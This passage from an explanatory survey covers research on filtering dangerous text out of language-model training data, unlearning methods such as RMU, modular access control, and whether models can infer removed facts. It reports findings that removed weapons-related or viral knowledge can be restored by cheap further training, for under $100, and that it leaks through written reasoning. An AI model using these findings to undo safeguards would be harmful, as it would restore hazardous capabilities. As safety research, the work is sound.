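The filtered models generally did not say they lacked medical knowledge when asked medical questions, although a model with no such knowledge ideally would. Rathi and Radford trained the filtered models to chat, asked them health questions that people commonly search for, and had another model grade the answers. According to the paper's main text, token filtering made answers 10 times less correct and 4 times less relevant and coherent than the unfiltered model's, while a caption gives up to 20 times and 3 times.

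Removing the facts did not train the models to detect that they were missing. Some answers were obviously broken. When asked about bone cysts, one model called them a type of bacteria and then kept repeating the word "bacteria". Other answers were coherent but false, such as a confident statement that dry lips could be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. A fluent false answer might frustrate someone who wants to do harm, but it could also seriously mislead a patient.

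Refusal training can address this. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, then tested it on new examples of both. They also measured how much further training it took to restore each model's medical ability, compared with a model treated with the unlearning method RMU. These are the results for the largest models:

| Method | Training needed to restore medical ability, compared with RMU | Behaviour after refusal training |
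|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.5 times as much | Refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions |
| Token masking | 3 times as much | Refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model |
| Token removal | 13 times as much | Refused twice as many health questions as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in other refusals |

Token removal was the hardest to reverse and left the model best able to tell which questions to refuse. Document filtering, the more common method, was only slightly harder to reverse than unlearning, and it left a model that could not reliably make that distinction.

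Rathi and Radford suggest that models learn to refuse medical questions because the words are unfamiliar. If so, that may also explain the poor result for document filtering, although they did not test this. A document filter leaves medical words in the documents it keeps, such as Napoleon's biography, so these words are more familiar to the model than words that a token filter has removed everywhere.

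### Protein models and the effect of size

Developers also filter the training data of specialised biological models. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns to predict hidden letters in these strings, and researchers use it to estimate, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually release these models openly, and some leave out viral data to make them less useful for designing dangerous viruses.

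Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested how well filtering works in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. The team, which included researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute, trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. Their widest filter also removed proteins that closely resembled viral ones.

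Filtering selectively reduced the models' ability, and the effect grew with size. The researchers compared each model's predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements, using a correlation in which 1 would mean perfect agreement in ranking. From the smallest model to the largest, this correlation improved as follows:

| Proteins | Unfiltered models | Filtered models |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | +0.196 | +0.071 |
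| Non-viral | +0.232 | +0.231 |

The filtered models gained almost the full benefit of being larger on non-viral proteins, but only about a third of it on viral ones.

However, one family of viruses accounted for more than three quarters of the largest model's decline in predicting viral proteins. The unfiltered models had predicted this family best, which left the most room for decline. Removing more data also had diminishing returns. In models with 650 million parameters, the widest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest, but raised the loss on viral proteins only about 1.6 times as much.

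Further training on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, and the computing time cost less than $80 even for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that retraining the language models of O'Brien and colleagues would also cost less than $100 for someone who already had a suitable dataset. Most of the relevant protein data is public, so the price of data is less of an obstacle here than it may be for text about weapons.

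Scale, an AI company that studied genome models with two universities and two safety organisations, similarly reports that knowledge may persist in these models after filtering and that common techniques can recover it.

Like Rathi and Radford's results, the protein results show that filtering removes more ability from larger models. But the two studies differ on how model size affects the retraining needed to restore that ability, measured as a share of the original training. This share fell with size for medical ability in the language models, but rose for viral prediction in the protein models.

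Part of this difference may come from how the researchers chose the amount of training. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more text, so the retraining could grow in absolute terms and still become a smaller share. Maiwald and colleagues used the same amount for every size, so any increase in retraining also raised the share. They also trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so small differences between sizes are uncertain.

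To make filtering more durable, *DETER* (2026) combines it with suppression, which means training the model during pretraining to be worse at the unwanted subject. In its largest model, with about a billion parameters, this increased the amount of medical text needed to restore the lost performance about 20 times. That amount was still only 0.01% of the original training, so the method would be a small obstacle to someone who has the text.

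### Anthropic's filter for weapons-related text

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic removed text about actual chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data, instead of using a stand-in. They then compared models trained on the filtered text with models trained on the same number of unfiltered documents.

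On WMDP questions, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gets 25%, they calculated the reduction relative to the part of the score above chance:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%.

The filter removed a third of the model's measurable dangerous knowledge, but the model had very little to begin with. Its performance on general knowledge, ordinary science, code and prose did not drop significantly. The experiment supports filtering as a way to reduce dangerous knowledge selectively, but it can't show how well the same filter would work on a model that knew much more. Chen and colleagues also left the effects of further training and of information in the prompt for future work.

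Choosing a filter can be hard. The researchers tested six kinds of classifier on harmful and harmless documents written by a language model. The best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model given written instructions about what counted as harmful. It scored 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed harmful documents and false alarms. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94.

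Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on all the training text, so Chen and colleagues used it only to check the documents that the small classifier had flagged. The resulting models had slightly more knowledge of weapons than models trained with no filter, although filtering with the small classifier alone worked. The researchers suggest that the two-stage filter failed because real web pages differed too much from the artificial test documents. A developer therefore can't rely on a classifier's test score and may have to train a model to find out whether the filter works.

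*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes experiments on filtering training data as expensive, error-prone and slow to give results. Companies have also published little about their own filters. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful text, but none gave precise details about what they had removed or how they had checked the effect.

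### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Any filter makes mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the biology classifier of O'Brien and colleagues had a precision of only 44% when set to catch 98% of the target documents, so more than half of what it flagged was harmless. A higher threshold for flagging would have let more of the unwanted text through.

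Shilov and colleagues took a different approach and trained on everything, but tried to confine the unwanted knowledge to a part of the network that they could delete. For an experiment on English Wikipedia, they wanted a model with 254 million parameters to know nothing about biology. The method works as follows:

1. They reserved a small part of every layer for biology, including 64 of its 4,096 feed-forward units.
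2. When the model trained on an article labelled as biology, the whole network processed it, but only the reserved parts changed.
3. On a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved parts off, so that the rest of the network learned to work without them.
4. On all remaining articles, the network trained normally.
5. After training, they set the weights in the reserved parts to zero.

This can help even with mislabelled text. Once the labelled articles have made the reserved parts good at biology, an unlabelled passage about biology also tends to change those parts most. The researchers call this absorption, and they observed it by measuring how strongly different texts affected different weights.

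They estimated how much knowledge escapes in a smaller experiment, in which a model learned from children's stories in English and Spanish and was then supposed to lose its Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had trained on 965,000 tokens of it. The leakage was therefore

965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%.

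If a filter missed the same text, leakage would be 100%, because the model would learn from all of it in the usual way. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though all of these models are tiny.

In the Wikipedia experiment, the method removed more biology knowledge than either a filter that discarded only biology articles or a stricter one that also discarded medicine, chemistry and earth science. It damaged knowledge of those related subjects less than the stricter filter did, but training needed about 5–6% more computing power to reach the same general ability. Restoring the lost biology knowledge took about as much further training as it did after the stricter filter, and seven times as much as it did after RMU.

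Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, applied a similar idea to four subjects at once: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. They added a small module for each subject to every layer of the model. Text on a subject always trains that subject's module but trains the shared network only some of the time. The developer can later switch each module on or off.

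A single model can then serve different users. A vaccine laboratory might get the virology module, a security company the cybersecurity module, and the public neither. A developer using filtering would have to train a separate model for each version. In the main experiment, one training run produced five versions that closely matched five separately filtered models, with a fifth of the training compute. The virology module also worked as well with all the others switched on as it did alone, so a developer could in principle offer all 16 combinations of the four modules.

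Roland and colleagues express a model's remaining ability as a compute ratio, the share of its training that an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss. A ratio of 1 means the model has kept all of its ability. When the researchers labelled only half of the training data, the ratio for the unwanted subjects was 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering. With filtering, the unlabelled text trained the whole model, whereas the modules seem to have absorbed much of it.

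Even 0.60 leaves considerable ability by this measure. It corresponds to a slowdown of less than 2x, far from the 7,000x that Rathi and Radford report, although the two studies used different data and calculated their baselines differently. Some of the ability may remain because a model can predict much of a virology article from general English. Roland and colleagues use this to explain why both filtering and modules remove more as models grow from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that small models mainly learn general patterns of language, which a filter leaves in place, while large models learn more about the specific subject.

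Modules would also add work for a developer, who would still have to protect the complete model, with all its dangerous knowledge, from theft. Nobody has tested whether the separation survives the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, and the study measured loss rather than what the models could help someone do.

Related work suggests that the separation has to happen during training and with consistent labels:

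- *Memorization Sinks* (2025) confines memorised passages to dedicated neurons. The method worked even in small models, but less well when repetitions of a passage did not consistently use the same neurons.
- *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tried to find the weights behind 34 facts after training. In a network with 67 million parameters, weak edits left the facts in place, and stronger ones damaged neighbouring facts or ordinary text.

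### Which abilities can a filter separate?

A filter works only if the unwanted ability comes from text that a developer can identify and do without. This may explain why filtering has worked better on subject knowledge than on bad conduct. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can be rude, or try to comply with a harmful request, without any precise knowledge, so removing examples does little to prevent this behavior. Scientific facts, by contrast, are precise and appear in only a small share of documents.

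They support this with tests on models from Maini and colleagues, who had filtered out harmful web pages in general rather than pages on one subject. Those models were not consistently harder to retrain for harmful purposes than models trained on unfiltered data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

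Some dangerous abilities depend on the same knowledge as useful ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of cybersecurity, where defending a system requires understanding how others might attack it. Roland and colleagues included cybersecurity among their modules, but their method removes the whole subject, so defenders would lose the model's help as well. They concede that no method may be able to separate abilities that overlap this much.

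Biology has the same problem to a lesser degree. When Chen and colleagues made their filter more aggressive, the models lost ordinary chemistry and biology first. A filter also has to select text by subject, because nobody can yet efficiently measure how much each passage contributes to a dangerous ability. Rathi and Radford warn that a filter may miss some influential passages because they contain no obvious knowledge of the subject, and that a sufficiently capable model might learn a great deal from the few it misses.

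## What happens when facts are removed after training?

Filtering has to happen before training, so a developer who finds dangerous knowledge in a finished model would have to train a new one to filter it out. Unlearning changes the existing model, which takes far less computation. Gu and colleagues ran one common method, RMU, on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters in about four minutes on two graphics processors.

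RMU sharply lowers a model's scores on questions about the domain targeted for removal. But the model may retain other facts that imply the targeted ones, include the targeted facts in its written reasoning, or output made-up answers instead of "I don't know."

### How RMU works

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU, or "representation misdirection for unlearning", together with the WMDP questions that O'Brien and colleagues later used to test filtering.

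When a model reads a text, each layer turns every token into a list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. RMU trains the model so that text from the forget domain produces meaningless activations at one fairly early layer, which leaves the later layers with little to work on. Text on other subjects should produce the same activations as before. The training minimises

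L = L_forget + α × L_retain,

L_forget = average of ‖M(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens t of the forget text,

L_retain = average of ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖² over the tokens t of other text,

where M(t) stands for the activations of the model in training and M₀(t) for those of the original. The vector u is a random direction of length 1 that stays the same throughout, c sets how large the meaningless activations should be, and α sets how much weight to give to preserving everything else.

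Suppose a layer produced only two numbers for each word, with u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 10. The target for forget text is then (6, 8). If a word in a paper about viruses produces (2, 1), its forget loss is (2 − 6)² + (1 − 8)² = 65, and training moves its output towards (6, 8). The outputs for all the other words in the paper move towards the same point, so the later layers lose the information that distinguishes the words. A word in a biography of Napoleon that originally produced (2, 1) has no loss as long as it still produces (2, 1).

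The forget text consisted of biology papers and documents about attacks on computers, and the other text came from Wikipedia. Li, Pan and colleagues did not train on the WMDP questions themselves, because they wanted the model to lose the whole subject. These are the scores before and after RMU, in per cent, where guessing would give 25%:

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | General knowledge (MMLU) |
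|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, 7 billion parameters | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi, 34 billion | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral, 8 × 7 billion | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Three older methods did worse on Zephyr. The best of them lowered the biology score only to 43.8%, and general knowledge fell to 51.2%.

Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, so a model with no knowledge of biology could score higher than these models did. This suggests that RMU stops a model from processing the questions properly, regardless of what knowledge it retains.

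RMU also removed too much. Zephyr kept its scores in college biology and computer science but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. The Wikipedia text provided little information about where the dangerous part of a subject ends. Li, Pan and colleagues did not apply RMU to chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

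They also acknowledged that RMU, which changes the weights of only three layers, may obscure knowledge more than it removes it. Later work has often found the knowledge still present, and Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues conclude in *Leak@k* that almost all existing unlearning methods fail to make models truly forget. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that tests can overstate or understate how well unlearning worked. Some tests teach the model new information while checking what it remembers, so they can make successful unlearning look like a failure.

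### Facts that other facts imply

Even a method that completely erased a fact would leave the facts that imply it. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, studied this with invented families. Suppose a model knows five facts about one of them:

- Camila's child is Wyatt.
- Wyatt's father is Xavier.
- Xavier's child is Wyatt.
- Camila's husband is Xavier.
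- Xavier's wife is Camila.

A developer wants the model to forget that Wyatt is Camila's child. If the developer removes only that fact, anyone can still deduce it from the other four, because the study's rules treat a husband's child as his wife's child too. The developer also has to remove either both statements that Xavier is Wyatt's father or both statements about Xavier and Camila's marriage, which brings the total to three of the five facts.

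Wu and colleagues call this deep unlearning. They measure it by recall, the share of the necessary facts that a method has removed:

recall = max |U ∩ U*| / |U*|,

where U is the set of facts the method removed and U* is a set that would be just enough to block every deduction. The formula takes the maximum because there are usually several such sets. If a method removes "Camila's child is Wyatt" and "Wyatt's father is Xavier", its recall is 2/3. The fact is still deducible, because the model knows that Xavier's child is Wyatt. A second measure, accuracy, is the share of all other facts that the model still knows.

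The full experiment used 100 invented people, with 400 facts about family relationships, 300 about birth years, birthplaces and jobs, and 48 rules of deduction. The researchers taught these facts to four models and then tried to remove one family relationship at a time, 55 in all. Removing a single fact could require removing more than ten others.

Researchers compared four methods for removing facts from a trained model. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on the unwanted fact. Negative preference optimization (NPO) does something similar but limits how far the model drifts from the original. The task vector method trains a copy of the model heavily on the fact and subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. "Who's Harry Potter" also trains such a copy, but then lowers the probability of the tokens the copy favours.

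The table gives the share of other facts that each model kept when recall reached at least 80%:

| Method | GPT2-XL | Phi-1.5 | Llama 2 (7 billion) | Llama 3 (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 66% | 62% | 77% | 72% |
| NPO | 53% | 41% | 69% | 74% |
| Task vector | 56% | 56% | 64% | 63% |
| Who's Harry Potter | 13% | 21% | 7% | 19% |

Even the best result, 77%, means that the model lost about 160 of its 700 or so other facts to forget one. The true loss is probably higher, because a recall of 80% can still leave the fact deducible. By contrast, gradient ascent could remove just the target fact with little other damage. The losses were concentrated near the target. At the same level of recall, gradient ascent left the Llama models with more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships.

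The three best methods were more effective on the larger models. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models represent the connections between facts better, so removing one fact also weakens related ones. But they tested only two small models and two larger ones, from different families.

The measure shows whether a fact follows from the facts left in the model, not whether the model deduces it. This difference may not matter for privacy, because a person who obtains the remaining facts can deduce the missing one. Deleting entries from an outside database has the same weakness if other entries imply the deleted ones.

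Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, studied this problem in much larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, using facts the models had probably learned in pretraining. A model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley from the Harry Potter novels are siblings may still know that both are children of Arthur and Molly, which implies the forgotten fact.

Their method first searches the model for chains of facts that support the target. It then selects facts to remove so that every chain breaks and the model's total confidence in the removed facts is as low as possible. Suppose the model is 90% confident that Arthur is Ron's father and 70% confident that he is Ginny's, and 80% confident that Molly is Ron's mother and 60% confident that she is Ginny's. The method selects the two facts about Ginny's parents, because their total of 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3 is the lowest that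 breaks both chains. The model keeps its knowledge of Ron's parents.

In tests, models could still reliably infer the target facts when only those facts were removed, while removing every supporting fact could severely damage the models. The selective method made models forget the target facts more deeply than the first approach and avoided much of the damage caused by the second. However, it can break only the chains of supporting facts that it finds. Some chains ran through people who appeared in the model's internal activations but not in its answers, so a search based on answers alone would have missed them.

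### Models that write out their reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its steps before it answers, and a forgotten fact can appear in those steps. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, applied RMU to two reasoning models that DeepSeek made from Llama and Qwen models. They asked the models the WMDP questions and had OpenAI's o3-mini check the written reasoning. They counted reasoning as a leak if it added relevant knowledge, correctly ruled out a wrong option, or pointed to the right answer.

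| Measure | Llama, 8 billion | Qwen, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers on WMDP | 61.8% → 30.7% | 75.7% → 30.6% |
| Reasoning that leaked information | 72.5% → 19.7% | 86.5% → 31.2% |
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 33.3% → 26.0% | 53.3% → 33.3% |
| Varied maths problems (MATH-500) | 86.0% → 86.4% | 93.8% → 72.9% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 38.9% → 36.0% | 50.0% → 40.5% |
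| General knowledge (MMLU) | 53.0% → 46.0% | 73.4% → 68.2% |

Both models seemed to have lost nearly all of the knowledge, judging by their final answers, but a fifth to almost a third of their reasoning still contained some of it. Telling the models to skip the reasoning hardly helped. Some leaks may not be memories, since a model that knows ordinary biology can sometimes rule out a wrong option. A model that had never learned the subject would have shown how often this happens, but the study did not include one.

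The Llama model's loss of general reasoning was modest. Its seven-point drop on AIME amounts to about two problems, since the test has only 30. The Qwen model lost much more, including 21 points on MATH-500, although neither maths test involves weapons. NPO did even more damage, reducing the Qwen model's score to zero on all three reasoning tests.

Wang, Fan and colleagues then extended RMU by having the model write reasoning about the forget text and scrambling the activations for that reasoning too. They also added worked maths solutions to the material whose activations should stay the same. Leaks fell to 1% for the Llama model and zero for Qwen. Average scores on the three reasoning tests stayed close to the original ones, at 52.6% for Llama (originally 52.7%) and 63.0% for Qwen (originally 65.7%).

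Both changes were necessary. Without the maths solutions, the Llama model solved none of the problems on the three tests, and the Qwen model's average fell to 16.9%. Without them, the method suppressed reasoning in general as well as reasoning about the forget domain. Even with the full version, general knowledge scores were about five to seven points below their original level.

*REDaCT* (2026), a more recent method, also aims to remove information from both a model's reasoning and its answers. Its definition of success includes preventing the model from indirectly reconstructing the removed information as it reasons.

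### Admissions, nonsense and false answers

Models treated with RMU alone rarely respond that they lack the information. Gu and colleagues give an example involving Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because of heart risks. The model treated with RMU made up a description of the drug, while the one treated with NPO repeated meaningless tokens.

Unlearning can also make models answer questions on harmless subjects with nonsense, although nonsense is easy to recognise. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) gives examples of everyday questions that models answered well before unlearning and very badly afterwards. Asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, one model repeated the word "here". Another answered a question about keeping teeth healthy with a sentence about eating raw fish. These selected examples do not show how common such failures are.

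*LLM Ghostbusters* (2026), summarising earlier work by Tan and colleagues, describes a trade-off: aggressive unlearning damages the model's other abilities and leads to nonsense, while mild unlearning lets the model replace the missing facts with fluent falsehoods.

Some methods train the model to give a false answer in place of the unwanted fact. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) tested whether this affects other subjects, using HaluEval, a large set of questions that measures how often a model hallucinates. Methods based on false answers substantially raised the hallucination rate on unrelated tasks. They also caused more hallucination than the other methods tested, relative to how much they made the model forget. The paper's explanation is that a model trained repeatedly on plausible falsehoods learns a general habit of producing them.

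Researchers have measured calibration after unlearning less often than accuracy. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) observes that earlier work judged unlearning mainly by how easily the knowledge returned. It proposes using unlearning to make a model less certain about chosen inputs, a change that accuracy alone cannot measure.

The best evidence on confidence comes from Gu and colleagues, who examined the probabilities that models assigned to the first token of a multiple-choice answer. After gradient ascent or NPO removed the knowledge, the models became more certain, concentrating their probability on very few tokens, often rare or irrelevant ones. When "I don't know" was one of five options in random order, the NPO model selected it 19% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

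RMU did not make the probabilities so extreme, and it seems to have done little harm to honesty on other subjects. Gu and colleagues had each model check its own answers to common-sense questions. The check agreed with the answer 88% of the time for the original model and 90% for the RMU model.

Training a model to admit ignorance can produce much more consistent refusals after some unlearning methods than after others. Gu and colleagues' refusal training moves the model's activations on forget text towards those that accompany a refusal. They asked the model each question about the forget domain twice. When the training followed an unlearning method called BLUR, the model declined 64% of the questions the first time and 63% both times. When it followed RMU, the model declined almost as many the first time, but only 45% both times.

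### Training a fresh model on the outputs

Unlearning usually leaves most of the model's original weights in place, which may explain why the knowledge returns so easily. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested this with a small model of 100 million parameters that had learned English and Korean equally. They also trained a model on only the English text, which is equivalent to filtering out the Korean perfectly.

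They then trained the bilingual model to give the same outputs as the English-only one, until the two behaved almost identically on both languages. But with further training on Korean, the formerly bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the English-only model learned it. A network that started from random weights and was trained to imitate the English-only model learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. Two models can therefore behave alike while one still has most of an ability in its weights.

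This suggested a way to make unlearning last. The researchers first applied an ordinary unlearning method and then trained a new network to imitate the result, a process called distillation. The new network can be trained on the original text, including the unwanted part, without learning much of the unwanted information. In ordinary pretraining, a model learns Napoleon's birthplace by being trained to predict "Ajaccio" after "Napoleon was born in". In distillation, the network learns to match the older model's probabilities for the next word. If unlearning has made those probabilities uninformative, the network has little chance to learn the birthplace.

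The new network would presumably also copy the older model's other behavior, including any supporting facts the older model still states and any false answers it gives. The experiments measured lost and retained abilities, so they do not show whether the new network would admit what it doesn't know.

Distillation made the loss of ability more durable after all three unlearning methods tested, and in some cases nearly as durable as filtering did. The goal of a second experiment was to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. RMU damaged the model even before distillation, leaving it with only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems right, compared with 80% for a method that trains for maximum uncertainty. Distillation after RMU also gave a less durable result, so the benefit of distillation seems to depend on how selective the unlearning was.

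Training a fresh network is expensive. Lee, Foote and colleagues therefore also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model, with weights

θ_start = (1 − α) × θ_unlearned + α × β × N,

where N is random noise, β sets its strength, and α sets how much of the old model to discard. With α = 0 the model keeps all its old weights, and with α = β = 1 it starts from scratch. A higher α made the lost ability harder to restore but required more training to repair the model's other abilities.

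At its strongest setting, this method matched the durability of perfect filtering with 60–80% of the computing power needed to retrain from scratch. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, while a filter has to classify all of it. In small models with clearly separated subjects, this considerably narrows the gap between filtering and removing facts after training. Perfect filtering is a demanding standard, because real filters make mistakes.

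The results on weapons-related knowledge were weaker. The method made unlearning more durable in Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, for both biology and cybersecurity. But general knowledge fell by almost 5% on average, and some competing methods balanced durable forgetting and general ability about as well. Lee, Foote and colleagues think they trained the model too little, using only 0.015% as much text as its original pretraining. They expect developers to do better, because many already distil large models into smaller ones to reduce running costs and could apply unlearning first.

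## Can a model work out a fact that was left out?

A fact missing from a model's memory can still follow from what remains, as it did for the invented families in the unlearning experiments. Whether the model can work it out depends on what the remaining data implies and how well the model reasons. Models have inferred simple hidden facts from thousands of clues in their training data, yet they often fail to combine two facts they learned separately. The strongest models can now prove theorems that were not in their training data. But no model can deduce the result of a measurement if nothing in its data implies it.

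### Derivable and observed facts

If a developer removes from the training text the theorem that there is no largest prime number, a model that understands prime numbers and reasons well enough can still prove it. It can't work out Napoleon's birthday or the height of Mont Blanc by reasoning alone, because the date has to come from a record and the height from a measurement.

A reader can guess many omitted facts from the remaining text but can't prove them. For example, if a text omits Napoleon's birthplace but mentions that his parents lived in Ajaccio, a reader can reasonably guess that he was born there.

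The data sets a limit on what any reasoner can achieve. If D is everything a model has learned from and F is the missing fact, the model cannot expect to be right more often than

max P(F = f | D) over all possible values f,

which is the probability of the best available guess. For a theorem that follows from D, the limit is 1. If the clues make Ajaccio 70% likely, it is 0.7. For an unrecorded birthday it is about 1/365, or 0.3%. Better reasoning can bring a model closer to the limit, but only more data can raise it.

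### Clues scattered across the training data

Research on out-of-context reasoning in language models began with experiments using invented chatbots. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recounts that Berglund and colleagues trained a model in 2023 on descriptions of Pangolin, a fictional chatbot that speaks German. When they later prompted the model as Pangolin, it answered in German.

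Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, asked whether a model could piece together knowledge that a developer had censored from its training data, using hints left in other documents. They tested this with five harmless tasks, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on all of them and GPT-4 on all but the functions task:

| Task | Training data | Hidden fact |
|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances from "City 50337" to known cities | The city is Paris |
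| Coins | Results of single flips | The coin lands heads 70% of the time |
| Functions | Pairs of inputs and outputs, such as 19 and 6 | The function divides by 3 and rounds down |
| Mixture of functions | Outputs from two unnamed functions | One subtracts 1 and the other multiplies by 3 |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden digits are odd or even | Which digits are 0 and which are 1 |

No single training example revealed the hidden fact. The researchers then asked the model about it in new ways, without including any training examples in the prompt or letting the model write out its reasoning.

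In the locations task, code names replaced Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The training data included about 5,000 statements about each, such as that City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, so that a close neighbour could not reveal the answer. The distances still determine the location. Each one places the hidden city on a circle around a known city. Two such circles cross at no more than two points, and a third distance usually shows which point is right.

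After this training, GPT-3.5 could identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about the country and its food. Its answers about the five cities were consistently better than a baseline that paired the same answers with the wrong codes. Its distance predictions were off by an average of 283 km for far-away cities, but were worse for cities within 2,000 km.

The ability was unreliable. GPT-3.5 never learned some of the functions, and smaller models had particular trouble with complex hidden structures. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both. GPT-3.5 did worse when Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt instead of fine-tuning it on them, which suggests that the fine-tuned model had combined the clues during training and not when it answered.

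The experiment shows that removing every explicit statement of a fact does not always prevent a model from learning it. However, there were far more clues than ordinary text would usually contain. GPT-3.5 had also already learned a great deal about Paris, so it only had to identify which city the code stood for, which is a different task from inferring that an unknown city exists.

### Why two facts can be harder than thousands

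In the same year, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They taught models the birth years of invented people and asked questions that required two of the learned facts. These are the main results for a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters:

| Facts supplied | Question | Guessing | Facts learned in training | Facts in the prompt |
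|---|---|---|---|---|
| The birth years of two people | Were they born in the same year? | 50.0% | 50.8% | 100.0% |
| One person's birth year, and that another person shares it | When was the other person born? | 5.0% | 5.0% | 100.0% |
| That two people each share a birth year with a third | Were the two born in the same year? | 50.0% | 50.5% | 89.3% |

Hu and colleagues trained the model until it could answer more than 90% of questions about the individual facts. It could also do the reasoning when the facts were in the prompt, and failed only when it had to recall both facts from its weights.

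Placing the two related facts next to each other in the training text barely helped, and neither did training on worked examples of the reasoning. Teaching the model to write down the relevant facts before answering helped when it had to recall two birth years, but not when it had to recall who shared a birth year with whom. The researchers concluded that the main obstacle was retrieving the facts rather than reasoning about them. Wang and colleagues' experiments showed that small networks have similar trouble with chains of facts.

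The two studies are compatible. GPT-3.5 had thousands of overlapping clues to the location of Paris, so it could miss many of them and still infer the answer. In the birth-year test, every question depended on two particular facts. The first study also used larger models, which may have been more capable.

Later work supports the idea that capability matters. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes teaching models about the habits of invented chatbots and then training them on sample replies. GPT-4o could use what it had learned about their habits to infer which chatbot had written the replies, at least for some habits. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this ability.

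Other recent examples concern general patterns rather than particular facts. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarises a study in which a model trained to give nineteenth-century bird names began to act as if it lived in the nineteenth century. In another study, a model trained on insecure code could report that its code was insecure. No published test of this kind seems to cover the leading models of 2026, so progress since GPT-4o is unknown.

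A model can also draw conclusions that its data does not support. In experiments with five language models, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (*Generalization or Hallucination?*, 2025) found that the same mechanism produces both sound and false inferences. A model learns to associate two things that occur together, whether or not one causes the other. Suppose everyone from Ajaccio in the training text is Corsican and a baker. When the model learns that a new person comes from Ajaccio, it may infer correctly that she is Corsican and wrongly that she is a baker. So even a model that fills in a missing fact may be using a method that often produces false conclusions.

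Sometimes a model appears to work out missing knowledge when it has actually read a little of it. GPT-2, for example, must have learned its basic French from scraps of French in English documents, because the French word for bread is arbitrary and can't be deduced from English alone. For a developer who relies on filtering, the result is much the same as if the model had inferred the knowledge. Better filtering can remove the scraps, but it can't stop a model from drawing a conclusion that follows from text the developer wants to keep.

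### Reinventing a forgotten algorithm

Mathematics and computer science allow a cleaner test, because software can check whether an answer is right. *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposed making a model forget a theorem or algorithm, along with its restatements and the intermediate results that lead to it, and then testing whether the model can derive it again from permitted starting points. Yang ran no experiments.

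In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this test with 20 classic algorithms and three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning to make each model stop revealing what it knew about one algorithm, then gave it a programming problem that needed a method as fast as that algorithm. The model could run its code, get feedback on failed attempts and try again.

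The models never recovered nine of the 20 algorithms without hints. These are the success rates for Gemma-4-12B on five of the 20:

| Algorithm | Purpose | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
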